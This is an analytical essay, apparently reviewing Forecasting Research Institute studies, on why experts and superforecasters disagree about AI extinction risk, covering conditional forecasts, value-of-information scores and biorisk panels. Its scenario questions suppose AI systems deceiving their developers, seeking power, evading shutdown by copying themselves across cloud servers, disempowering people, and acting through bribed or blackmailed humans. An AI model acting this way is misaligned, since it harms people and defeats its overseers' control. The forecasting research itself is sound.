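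## Can better short-term questions be found?

The best question from 2023 closed only 5% of the gap, perhaps because participants and staff wrote the questions in a hurry. FRI tried a slower search in a separate project from May 2022 to October 2023. The questions it found were much better than the popular ones on forecasting sites, but they still left about 99% of a forecaster's uncertainty unresolved.

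### How an interview becomes a tree

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or related fields and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They wanted people with a range of views but mostly recruited people worried about AI. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

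Each interview produced a conditional tree, a chain of yes-or-no events leading to the ultimate question, with a new forecast after each event. The interviewee first gave an overall probability of extinction. They then named events that were at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and would raise that probability the most. After choosing the best one, they gave the probability of extinction again, assuming the event had happened. They did the same for a later date, usually 2050, and then for 2070, to trace a path of increasingly strong warnings.

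On one interviewee's branch, AI has effectively blacklisted many people from some important part of administrative life by 2030, and the response is weak. By 2050, AI systems control much of the physical world, people die as a result, and the response is again inadequate. By 2070, nobody has built an artificial general intelligence that reliably pursues the goals people intend.

FRI's staff then wrote rules for resolving each event. The first question resolves yes if AI systems in any country do one of five things by 2030, such as cutting 1% of the population off from their assets for a year or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. Anyone can check these thresholds, but the question leaves out the feeble response, which was half of the interviewee's idea.

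The 24 interviews yielded 75 questions. The interviewers later regretted not asking how likely each event was, because a question's value of information (VOI) depends on that probability. Eight superforecasters supplied the missing forecasts. All eight had just taken part in the 2023 collaboration as skeptics, so their ratings are not independent evidence about what skeptics find informative.

### How much is "nine times as informative"?

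The superforecasters first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. FRI drew up a shortlist using these answers and those of five colleagues standing in for concerned experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. For comparison, they also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the trees had on average nine times the VOI of the popular ones. A difference this large would be unlikely if the two sets were equally informative (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, the ratio was 11, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

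The tree questions for 2030 scored an average of 1.2% of the maximum, and the popular ones just over 0.1%. Suppose a superforecaster puts the risk at 0.25%, the group's average, and gives an event a 30% chance. For a question about that event to score 1.2%, the forecaster would have to expect to raise their risk estimate to about 0.41% if the event happened and lower it to 0.18% if it didn't. With a popular question, the same forecaster would move to about 0.30% if the event happened and 0.23% if it didn't.

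The table gives average ratings for eight tree questions and, in the last two rows, the two highest-scoring popular questions. Eleven concerned experts also rated some of the questions, but only four to six rated each one.

| Event | Due by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: percent of maximum | Experts: chance | Experts: percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of assets, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
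| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
| Experts judge that cheap, extinction-level pathogens are feasible | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| An inquiry or a top lab finds that its AI acted deceptively | 2030 | 32% | 0.98% | 66% | 0.85% |
| AI kills over a million people and the response barely reduces the danger | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | not asked | not asked |
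| Developers try to shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 54% | 3.00% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 38% | 0.54% | 19% | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists | 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment | 2027 | not given | 0.28% | not asked | not asked |
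| AI passes a demanding Turing test set up for a bet | 2030 | 43% | 0.27% | 57% | 0.15% |

One superforecaster accounts for most of the top 2030 score. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, so half of their original estimate came from scenarios in which the event occurs (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). For this forecaster, the question scored 25% of the maximum. Without that answer, the average falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%. Three of the other seven forecasters wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all. The top score for 2050 also depends on a single strong opinion.

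The nine-to-one ratio also compares questions FRI shortlisted with questions that were merely popular. FRI included one 2030 question chosen at random from the bottom half of its list, about AI systems buying goods on their own. It scored 0.02%, below seven of the ten popular questions, so screening may explain part of the advantage. McCaslin and colleagues expected their questions to score higher because, they point out, forecasting sites aren't trying to find informative questions.

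Popularity seems to have little to do with informativeness. The question with the most traders on Manifold (1,023) was whether AI would generate a full high-quality movie by 2028, and the superforecasters rated its informativeness at zero. FRI later posted some of its best questions publicly. By January 2025, the public version of the top 2030 question, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, had 16 forecasters and a combined forecast of 7.9%.

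### Are these different from the 2023 cruxes?

The newer questions are mostly similar to the earlier ones. The superforecasters again responded to concrete harm, and the concerned experts responded to whether people can align AI. Of the 21 experts interviewed, 15 named a sign related to alignment among the best warnings. A version of the question about developers shutting down an AI that seeks power was already among the skeptics' top cruxes in 2023.

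The revenue question is more surprising because the 2023 skeptics had expected to learn nothing from rapid economic growth. Questions about whether trusted people would change their minds topped both lists in 2023 but are not at the top of this one. The scores are not directly comparable with the 2023 medians, though, because McCaslin and colleagues report averages, which one person's very high score can raise a great deal.

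The experts found the later questions far more informative. For them, questions due by 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum, against 5.9% for those due between 2040 and 2070, and this difference remains when any one question or respondent is left out. The superforecasters found near and distant questions almost equally informative. For the experts, at least, the search for short-term questions may have focused on years that are too early.

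The experts' best question was whether the world will lack aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2070. A yes would also move the two groups in opposite directions, on average raising the experts' estimates by half and lowering the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all.

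Another of the experts' answers was that extinction would be nearly twice as likely if AI shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary questioned this because the shock might frighten governments into acting. FRI replied that very few experts had answered the question and that this kind of harm might not provoke much of a reaction.

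FRI used the value of discrimination (VOD) only to help pick the shortlist and didn't publish it for these questions. The study therefore shows that careful interviews can find more informative questions, but not that those questions would reduce disagreement between opponents. If the shutting-out event happened, the experts' average forecast would rise from 17% to about 32%, while half of the superforecasters would keep or lower their forecasts.

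### What if several warnings came true?

The 2023 study left open whether several bad events together would persuade the skeptics. McCaslin and colleagues examined this with seven of the superforecasters in early 2024, using four events from the table: AI shutting people out, cheap extinction-level pathogens, a million deaths from AI, and an attempt to shut down a power-seeking system. Each forecaster estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of outcomes, and the risk of extinction if that combination occurred.

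By then the group's average risk estimate was 0.94%, after two members had raised their own estimates, one from 1% to 4.2%. The group thought there was a 2.82% chance that both the pathogen event and the million deaths would happen, and in that case the average rises to 6.21%. This scenario accounts for almost a fifth of the group's total risk estimate (2.82% × 6.21% is about 0.18 percentage points, out of 0.94). If neither event happens, the average halves.

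If all four events happened, the average would rise from below 1% to about 10%, a 10.7-fold increase. That is a large change, but the result would still be lower than the 17% the concerned experts already gave. Two of the four events might not happen until 2050.

### Biological risk, where a near-term condition did move forecasts

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts about epidemics from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. FRI asked them for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, by accident or on purpose. It then asked again under 13 assumptions about what large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) could do by early 2026.

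| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies block attempts to get around their safeguards and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders | 0.4% |

FRI describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

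A fivefold rise is smaller than the tenfold rise that the METR finding would have caused in the median skeptic's forecast in 2023. A question about the virology result would still have been unusually informative. If the medians are treated as one person's forecasts, the question would be worth about 3% of the maximum to someone who gave the result a 5% chance, and about 7.5% to someone who gave it 10%. More important, the study is good evidence that a near-term AI result can change forecasts of a disaster, but it is no evidence that such a result can close a gap between groups, because the experts and superforecasters started with similar forecasts and raised them together.

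The condition was also met within a few months of the survey. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in a test in April 2025. If people had changed their forecasts as much as the panel's conditional forecasts implied, the median would then have been around 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a slightly broader question about 2028 some months later, the median was again 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The second group may have been different people, or unaware of the test, so this is only a hint that conditional forecasts overstate how much people will change their forecasts.

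These 77 forecasters then saw the results of a real randomized trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The three core tasks were completed by 6.6% of those with internet access alone and 5.2% of those who also had LLMs. The median forecasts had been 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the LLM group. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

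The spread of forecasts also narrowed. Before the trial, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so individuals can disagree widely even when medians are similar. But the forecasters saw one another's answers as well as the result, and Parry and colleagues can't say which of the two narrowed the range.

### Horizon, causal path or size of harm?

The biological question concerned a year in the near future and FRI's usual question concerns 2100, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a near-term condition can also shift forecasts for 2100. In a May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. Their median for 2100 was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matched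 or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical work. The effect was weaker for 2100 than for 2030, since the same change multiplied the estimated risk of a catastrophe by 2030 about twelvefold. But this "rapid progress" scenario combines many events, and no single question in 2023 covered so much.

The causal path is also easier to see in biology. If more people can make a dangerous virus, more of them may release one, and both groups can reason from past outbreaks and laboratory accidents. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* traces one such path and estimates the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% with AI help. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed it gave similar medians, though all were very uncertain.

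The evidence suggests that disagreement depends more on the size of the harm than on how clear the path to it is. In the 2026 survey, experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. The question covered many possible paths, from power grid faults to cyberattacks, yet the two groups nearly agreed. Within biology, where the path is fairly clear, disagreement grows with the death toll. The groups gave similar answers for an epidemic killing 100,000 people. In the 2022 tournament, the ratio between their forecasts was about 2.5 for an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of humanity and, on Clancy's estimate, 140 for extinction.

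The size of the harm doesn't perfectly predict disagreement either. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that in 2022 the two groups gave similar probabilities that a natural pathogen would kill more than 10% of humanity, 0.85% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. Natural plagues, like asteroids, have a long historical record, which engineered plagues lack. Forecasters seem to disagree when the harm goes well beyond anything in the record, and AI capabilities measured by 2030 may give them little evidence about how likely such harm is.

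## Could the method itself make the effects look small?

FRI's method could have made the effects look small even if the dispute depended on events before 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues raise several ways this might have happened, none of which requires the two sides to have different worldviews. The most obvious one, the arithmetic of very small probabilities, explains little. Two others cast more doubt on the result. FRI asked about events one at a time, and participants may have pictured different events when they read the same question.

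### The limit on expected changes of mind

The median skeptic put the risk at 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone with this forecast can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%. Possible future forecasts have to average out to the current one, and a 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes 0.1% to that average, so the forecast would have to be zero in every other case.

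The chance that a forecast ever rises to a given higher level is at most the current forecast divided by that level. The median skeptic therefore has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 5%, and at most a 0.4% chance of reaching 25%, where the median concerned participant started. This limit applies to everything the skeptic could learn by 2030, however many questions FRI asks.

This explains why no skeptic could expect to become very worried, but it doesn't explain why the questions scored so low. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if it happened and to zero if it didn't. A question about that event would score 29% of the maximum. The skeptics' best question due by 2030 had a median score of 1.15%.

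The limit hardly affects the concerned group, whose forecasts have much further to fall. Someone whose forecast is 25% can consistently expect a 75% chance of dropping to 1%, provided they would rise to 97% otherwise. The limit therefore can't explain why the median concerned participant would drop only to 22.78% if METR did not find the three dangerous abilities by 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that no single question is likely to reduce a large disagreement much, because if one existed, the two people would already disagree less. Their own illustration is a counterexample, in which two invented forecasters put the risk at 1% and 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1% if it didn't, but one gives that growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Learning whether the growth happened would remove 99% of their disagreement.

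FRI's way of enforcing the averaging rule may have removed a few large effects. It discarded 13 of participants' 647 sets of forecasts. In six, the person's forecast of the risk if the event happened was too high to be consistent with their overall forecast, and they didn't correct it. The other seven implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100% if the event didn't happen. Both kinds of answer make a question look very informative. Four of the 13 were about whether superforecasters would raise their estimates, which was already the skeptics' most informative question. Its true score may therefore be somewhat higher, but discarding 2% of the answers can't have changed the overall results.

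### What if several events happen together?

Participants said how their forecast would change after a single event, but not after several events together. By 2030, they will know the answers to all 33 distinct questions due by then.

Two questions together are worth at most the sum of their separate shares if they are independent given the outcome. This means that someone who already knew whether the catastrophe would happen could learn nothing about one answer from the other.

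Questions add less information when they overlap. The ten-minute and one-hour versions of the METR question scored 1.74% and 1.35% for the concerned group, but anyone who knows the answer to one would learn almost nothing from the other. Many of FRI's other questions probably overlap too. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues expect that if METR finds power-seeking in AI, AI is also more likely to write and deploy better AI on its own.

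The median shares of the 33 questions, counting one version of each, add up to about 14% for the concerned group and 3% for the skeptics. These totals are crude because a sum of medians doesn't describe any particular participant, and the median skeptic's best question exceeded the skeptics' total on its own. Still, they suggest that the typical concerned participant would have most of their uncertainty left after learning every answer.

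Questions that matter only in combination are the exception, because together they can be worth more than the sum of their shares. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 25% and thinks two events are independent and each 50% likely: AI produces very fast economic growth, and developers show that they can reliably control AI. The table gives the forecaster's risk estimate for each combination of outcomes.

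| | Developers can control AI | Developers can't control AI |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast growth | 5% | 45% |
| No very fast growth | 25% | 25% |

Learning only about growth leaves the forecaster at 25% either way, so that question scores zero. Learning only about control moves them to 15% or 35%, which scores about 5% of the maximum. Learning both scores about 11%, more than twice the two separate scores combined. One participant reasoned similarly about US growth, a question that scored zero on its own but could still have mattered alongside another.

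FRI came closest to testing this when McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about four alarming events together, which raised their average estimate to about 10%. So several such events could move skeptics much further than any single one, without closing the gap.

Nobody has asked the concerned group the opposite question: how far would several pieces of good news together lower their estimates? Their estimates could fall enough to close most of the gap between the groups, so this is the most important missing evidence. Asking about single events shows that each 2030 question is weak on its own, but it can't show that all the events up to 2030 will together settle little.

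### What if the other side is right about the odds?

Kim, the skeptic who would move to 5% after a positive METR finding, expected to learn little from the question because VOI weights an event by the person's own probability of it. If the concerned group is right about the odds, the question would change Kim's estimate much more, on average, than Kim expected.

Rosenberg and colleagues examine whether the method makes the effects look small by using "counterpart credences", which weight one side's reactions by the other side's probabilities. The table shows the skeptics' median value of information (VOI) calculated both ways, in millionths. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, a perfect question has a VOI of about 3,400 millionths.

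| Event by 2030 | VOI with the skeptics' odds | VOI with the concerned group's odds |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 160 | 280 |
| METR finds the three dangerous abilities | 0.76 | 91 |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 3.4 | 44 |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could kill everyone by 2100 | 7.2 | 38 |
| AI causes two disasters of increasing size | 0.48 | 28 |
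| A leading AI model shows that it can keep deceiving human experts | 0.47 | 27 |
| AI reliably writes long, bug-free programs | 0 | 0 |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0 | 0 |

Three of these scores rise more than 50-fold, so the skeptics' low scores partly reflect how unlikely they think the events are. But the scores for 17 of the 37 questions stay at zero, because an event's probability doesn't affect the score when neither answer would change the skeptics' forecasts.

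Even the questions that gain most would leave the skeptics far from the concerned group. The median skeptic would reach only about 0.3% if they accepted the concerned group's 25% chance of the METR finding, and 1% if they became certain of it. Kim and Gus, the two skeptics who would react most strongly to the finding, would reach about 1.3% and 1.5% if they accepted the 25%, both still below the lowest final forecast in the concerned group.

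The same exercise in reverse lowers the value of the concerned group's best questions. With the skeptics' odds, the question about alignment researchers falls to about a third of its previous value. The best question due by 2030 becomes whether experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment, and its value is less than half the previous value of the researchers question.

The 5% figure uses a compromise between Blake's and Yael's odds, not the skeptics' odds alone. Different odds would change how surprised each side would be, but most of the gap would still remain.

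### The same words can describe different events

FRI's questions reduce a wide range of possible events to a single yes or no. Rosenberg and colleagues, who credit the point to Alex Lawsen, give the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system defying powerful governments, while someone who doubts it may assume that nearly every yes would come from a technicality.

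Suppose Mara and Jonas, the invented forecasters from earlier, would react identically to any particular event. Both would put the risk at 1% if an AI briefly dodged a shutdown command in a laboratory, and at 30% if an AI held off a government trying to switch it off. If the answer is yes, Mara thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will be of the second kind, while Jonas thinks there is a 2% chance. Mara's risk forecast assuming a yes is therefore 15.5%, and Jonas's is 1.6%.

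Their apparent 14-point disagreement about what the event would mean is really a disagreement about which event is coming, and it would vanish once they saw the event. That favors the parameter reading, but FRI's method would count it as evidence against that reading. The METR question is broad enough to allow this. An AI could evade shutdown by renting servers from several cloud companies so that one copy always survives, or by breaking into secured computing centers, which is far harder and more alarming.

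Differences in what people imagine could explain part of the gap after a positive finding, but probably not most of it. Kim and Gus both had an alarming version in mind: Kim's 5% was for a finding that was "real", and Gus's was for a strong demonstration. They still ended up 20 points below the median concerned participant, who would be at 25%. This is a rough test, and two people are slim evidence.

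Stella and Vincent, both in the concerned group, interpreted the question about explosive growth in the world economy by 2070 very differently. If the answer turned out to be yes, Stella would put the risk at 1% and Vincent at 60%. Stella noticed that the rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she thought a yes would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Vincent thought that economically useful AI and world-ending AI would have a lot in common, so he would take a yes as a warning.

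FRI's instructions were also ambiguous, because the risk "conditional on this question resolving positively" could account for only the effect of the event itself or for everything its occurrence would reveal about the world. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to its AI forecasting tools, describes one tool for predicting what follows if the world turns out a certain way and another for predicting the effects of a choice.

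Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants gave the broader answer. But Flint, whom they quote in support, couldn't see how growth and extinction were linked, and wouldn't have changed forecasts at all. That looks more like an answer about cause and effect. If other skeptics answered the same way, some of their zeros reflect how they read the instructions, and they would have made larger updates under a broader reading.

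### How reliable are conditional forecasts?

There is little evidence on whether people are good at conditional forecasts like these. Researchers can't score a forecast if its condition never comes true, and if it does, they still have to wait until 2100. The best available check comes from three questions that FRI asked twice, with about ten minutes the first time and about an hour the second.

| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Disagreement removed |
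|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the three abilities | 10 minutes | 20% | 0.25% | 5.69% |
| | 1 hour | 25% | 1% | 5.35% |
| AI causes two disasters of increasing size | 10 minutes | 37% | 0.32% | 1.01% |
| | 1 hour | 17% | 1.30% | −0.89% |
| US adopts at least four of 12 AI policies | 10 minutes | 20% | 0.10% | −7.10% |
| US adopts at least five of the 12 | 1 hour | 18% | 0.10% | 0.05% |

The most worrying result is the concerned group's reversal on the disasters, which also changed the sign of the effect on disagreement. The strong divergence on the policy question also disappeared. Some of these changes may have other causes, since fewer people answered the quick versions and FRI changed the wording of the policy question.

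The headline result depends on the METR question, which would remove about as much disagreement in the one-hour version as in the quick one. But the skeptics' median risk estimate after each of the two alarming events was about four times as high in the one-hour version. FRI asked the other 30 questions only in the quick form, so it may have underestimated how strongly the skeptics would react to the events in them. Still, neither of the one-hour medians exceeded 1.3%.

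The 5% figure also depends on a forecast Yael was unsure of. Yael thought the METR finding was "probably a moderately doomy signal", but admitted to being confused and to somewhat contradicting an earlier answer. The question would remove about 10% of the disagreement with Blake if Yael had put the risk after a positive finding at 40% instead of 30.5%, and almost none if Yael had seen no connection between the finding and the risk. So 5% is a loose estimate, but the question is a weak crux even at 10%.

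People may also misjudge what will change their minds. The concerned group mostly didn't expect particular policies to affect their forecasts much. But within two months, three members had lowered their estimates because of actual or expected reactions to AI from regulators and the public, one of them by half. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent.

A broad shift in public attitudes is bigger news than a single law, but one of FRI's questions did ask about public attitudes. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 25% if at least 15% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem in 2030, and about 21% if fewer did. In 2023, by contrast, growing public concern had reassured people. Perhaps participants assumed that so much concern in 2030 would mean AI had done something terrible. Whatever the reason, this question didn't capture the kind of news that had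 moved them, so real events may change minds more than FRI's questions suggest.

The evidence from biology suggests that conditional forecasts can also be too large. One panel forecast that epidemic risk would rise fivefold if AI matched expert virologists, but that rise didn't appear in a later panel's forecasts. So conditional forecasts are unreliable, but there is no good reason to think they are always too small.

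The sample is also small. FRI calculated VOD for 121 pairs, but those pairs come from only 22 people, so replacing one person would change 11 pairs. FRI's resampling test examined how questions ranked by VOI and didn't put a range around the 5%. With so few people, the figure for a larger group could be higher or lower.

### Can AI forecasters do better?

AI systems could help with some of these problems, because they can answer thousands of related questions without getting tired. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But when FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional question was. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional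 questions, and expected it to improve gradually. FRI is working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within months.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) already publishes conditional forecasts made by AI. On its dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading models estimate the risk of various catastrophes each week and how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) justifies the project by pointing out that human estimates vary wildly and that the best models are now about as accurate as superforecasters. They match superforecasters on ordinary questions, so their conditional estimates probably deserve less trust than the unconditional ones.

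AI's clearest advantage is with combinations of events. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations, too many for a person to forecast one by one but manageable for an AI. Covering many combinations also helps separate events that cause an outcome from those that only signal it, because a forecaster can change one event while holding the others fixed. At least one company already tries something like this, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

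FRI is testing such forecasts with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it out many times, then compare how often each outcome follows with the forecasts. Conditional forecasts about AI risk lack this kind of feedback. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but Alexander thinks the difference in difficulty between ordinary, conditional and causal questions may be similar in both.

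Good results in Freeciv would show that an AI can work out how events are related, but not whether the people in the 2023 study predicted their own reactions correctly. To find that out, FRI would have to ask the same people for new forecasts as the events on its list happen or fail to happen.

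## Where do the two sides differ about the longer future?

Both sides of the 2023 collaboration expected AI to outdo people at nearly all economically useful mental work this century. They disagreed about what would follow and how many decades or centuries it would take. The evidence comes mostly from a survey that a participant suggested, in which FRI asked everyone about outcomes up to the year 3023.

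The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. It would count as having arrived once more than 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that it had. The median skeptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

### What 2100 might look like

Participants divided their probability among ten outcomes and a category for anything else. Four of the outcomes depend on how people in the median country rate their lives from 0 to 10. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, with a rating of 5.7. The table gives medians from Rosenberg and colleagues.

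| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI, or people using it, more than halves the population | 1% | 5% |
| Lives rate below 4, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 4% | 2% |
| Lives rate below 4, mainly because of AI itself | 2.5% | 1% |
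| Lives rate between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Lives rate above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| People develop powerful AI but don't deploy it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

The concerned group was also more hopeful than the skeptics. Its median chance of a world happier than any that exists now was 38%, nearly three times the skeptics'. The skeptics thought the most likely outcome was a world about as happy as today's, followed by one where powerful AI stays mostly unused. They were slightly more worried than the concerned group that AI would make life miserable. The two sides disagreed most about extinction, especially about AI killing everyone on purpose, where their medians differ by a factor of about 800.

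### Similar totals, at different times

FRI then grouped the first six outcomes in the table as very bad and asked how likely one of them was to happen in each of three periods.

| When one of the six happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a total risk of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, which can differ from the 30% total because each median can come from a different person. The two groups are therefore either ten points apart or about equal, depending on which total is used for the skeptics.

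The skeptics assign 12 percentage points of probability to the 22nd century and 20 points to the period from 2200 to 3023, or about 2.4 points per century. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the skeptics' probability as spread fairly evenly over the thousand years, which is only loosely true. Both groups seem to expect a dangerous period that eventually ends, but the skeptics' lasts at least a century longer.

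The similar totals are much weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the six outcomes include harms far milder than extinction. Before 2100, the three extinction outcomes make up about two-thirds of the total probability the concerned group gives to the six, but under 1% of the skeptics' total. FRI didn't ask for this breakdown after 2100. If the skeptics' proportions stayed the same, their 30% would include only about a 0.2% chance of extinction within a thousand years.

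The mix would probably shift, since several skeptics thought extinction would take a long time to bring about. James said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Blake mentioned a 4% forecast for extinction by 2200 on another platform, which is 20 times Blake's figure for an AI catastrophe by 2100, though the 4% may have covered extinction from any cause.

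The survey also changed both the kind of harm and the length of time at once. The concerned group's final median was about 170 times the skeptics' on the ultimate question, 4.6 times for the wider cluster of harms, still before 2100, and 1.3 times for that cluster over a thousand years. In ratio terms, most of the convergence comes from counting milder harms. In percentage points, counting milder harms widens the gap from 20 to 27, and it shrinks to 10 only with the longer horizon.

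### Why 2450 and not 2045?

FRI also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never". Only about ten people in each group answered, so 2450 is best read as "centuries away".

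The skeptics therefore expected AI to surpass people in 95% of domains by 2100 and then take about 350 years to become dominant. FRI looked for an explanation in the skeptics' written reasons and in follow-up calls with three of them.

Part of the disagreement is about the last 5% of tasks, which may matter a great deal. The skeptics expected a "long tail" of important work that still needs people, like the problems that had held up self-driving cars. They also pointed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are harder for machines than abstract reasoning, and argued that an AI needs physical abilities to gain control of physical resources. Two of them thought AI would improve only to a limited extent by learning from text, and they would expect faster progress if it could learn from sensory data as people do.

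Others stressed how slowly people adopt new technology. Ash reasoned that anything widely available in 2030 should already have had a consumer market in 2023, and so ruled out humanoid robots doing human-level work. Blake thought forecasters underestimate how attached people are to old tools. Powerful AI might also cost too much to run, or governments might restrict it.

Many skeptics also doubted that there would be a moment when AI displaced humans. They thought AI might remain a tool with effects like the internet's, that AI systems might keep one another in check, or that humans and AI might gradually merge.

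The concerned group replied that AI doesn't need robots. Quentin said it could work through computer systems, or through people it had bribed or blackmailed. Ume thought a clever combination of existing methods, with more computing power, would be enough to reach superintelligence. Quentin conceded that the delay in fitting AI into the economy was the skeptics' most interesting point.

The group's main argument was that AI would speed up AI research. Kim, a skeptic, gave two reasons for doubt. First, many technologies help to improve themselves without causing runaway progress. Books made it easier to write more books, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Second, AI companies could already hire many more clever people but don't because of the cost, so an AI researcher as good as a human one, at a similar price, might change little.

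Xander answered that the supply of inventive minds has been the main limit on economic growth. People take about 20 years to raise, and good researchers are hard to find and train, whereas a company can add digital minds as fast as it can build data centers. Xander had also spent only a dollar or two using GPT-4 to write long programs. Dean, another skeptic, objected that data centers take years to build and that manufacturers probably couldn't make even five times as many AI chips.

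This part of the dispute best fits the parameter reading. It depends on how much an AI researcher costs compared with a human one, how many chips are available and how long it takes to build a data center, all of which people can measure. Kim accepted that AI researchers more cost-effective than people would be "a different story".

### Would very fast growth be good news or bad?

The argument about speed also extends to economic growth. FRI asked whether, by 2070, world output in some year would exceed the highest level of any earlier year by more than 15%. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If the earlier peak were 2019's $84.6 trillion, output would have to pass $97.3 trillion.

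The concerned group's median forecast for growth was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. The groups' ranges, 15–75% and 0.1–11.2%, don't overlap. Across all 22 participants, the growth forecast had a correlation of 0.72 with the forecast for existential catastrophe, one of the highest for any question. It looks like this disagreement could explain the others.

It can't be, because participants didn't agree on what such growth would mean.

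| If the growth happens | Risk is higher | Risk is lower | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Skeptics | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Vincent and Stella are on the same side but read the question in opposite ways. Vincent's estimate started at 30% and would rise to 60% if the growth happened, while Stella's started at 10% and would fall to 1%. They would then be much further apart than the two groups' medians are now. If the growth didn't happen, Stella would be the more worried of the two, at 19.8% against Vincent's 13.9%. Xander's estimate would drop from 35% to about 25% if the growth happened, because humanity would have lived through a year with extremely capable AI.

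The skeptics also disagreed, though their estimates were much lower. If the growth happened, Ash would raise an estimate of 0.1% to 0.5%, while Dean, the skeptic who thought the growth most likely, would lower one of 1% to 0.7%. Flint and three others saw no connection.

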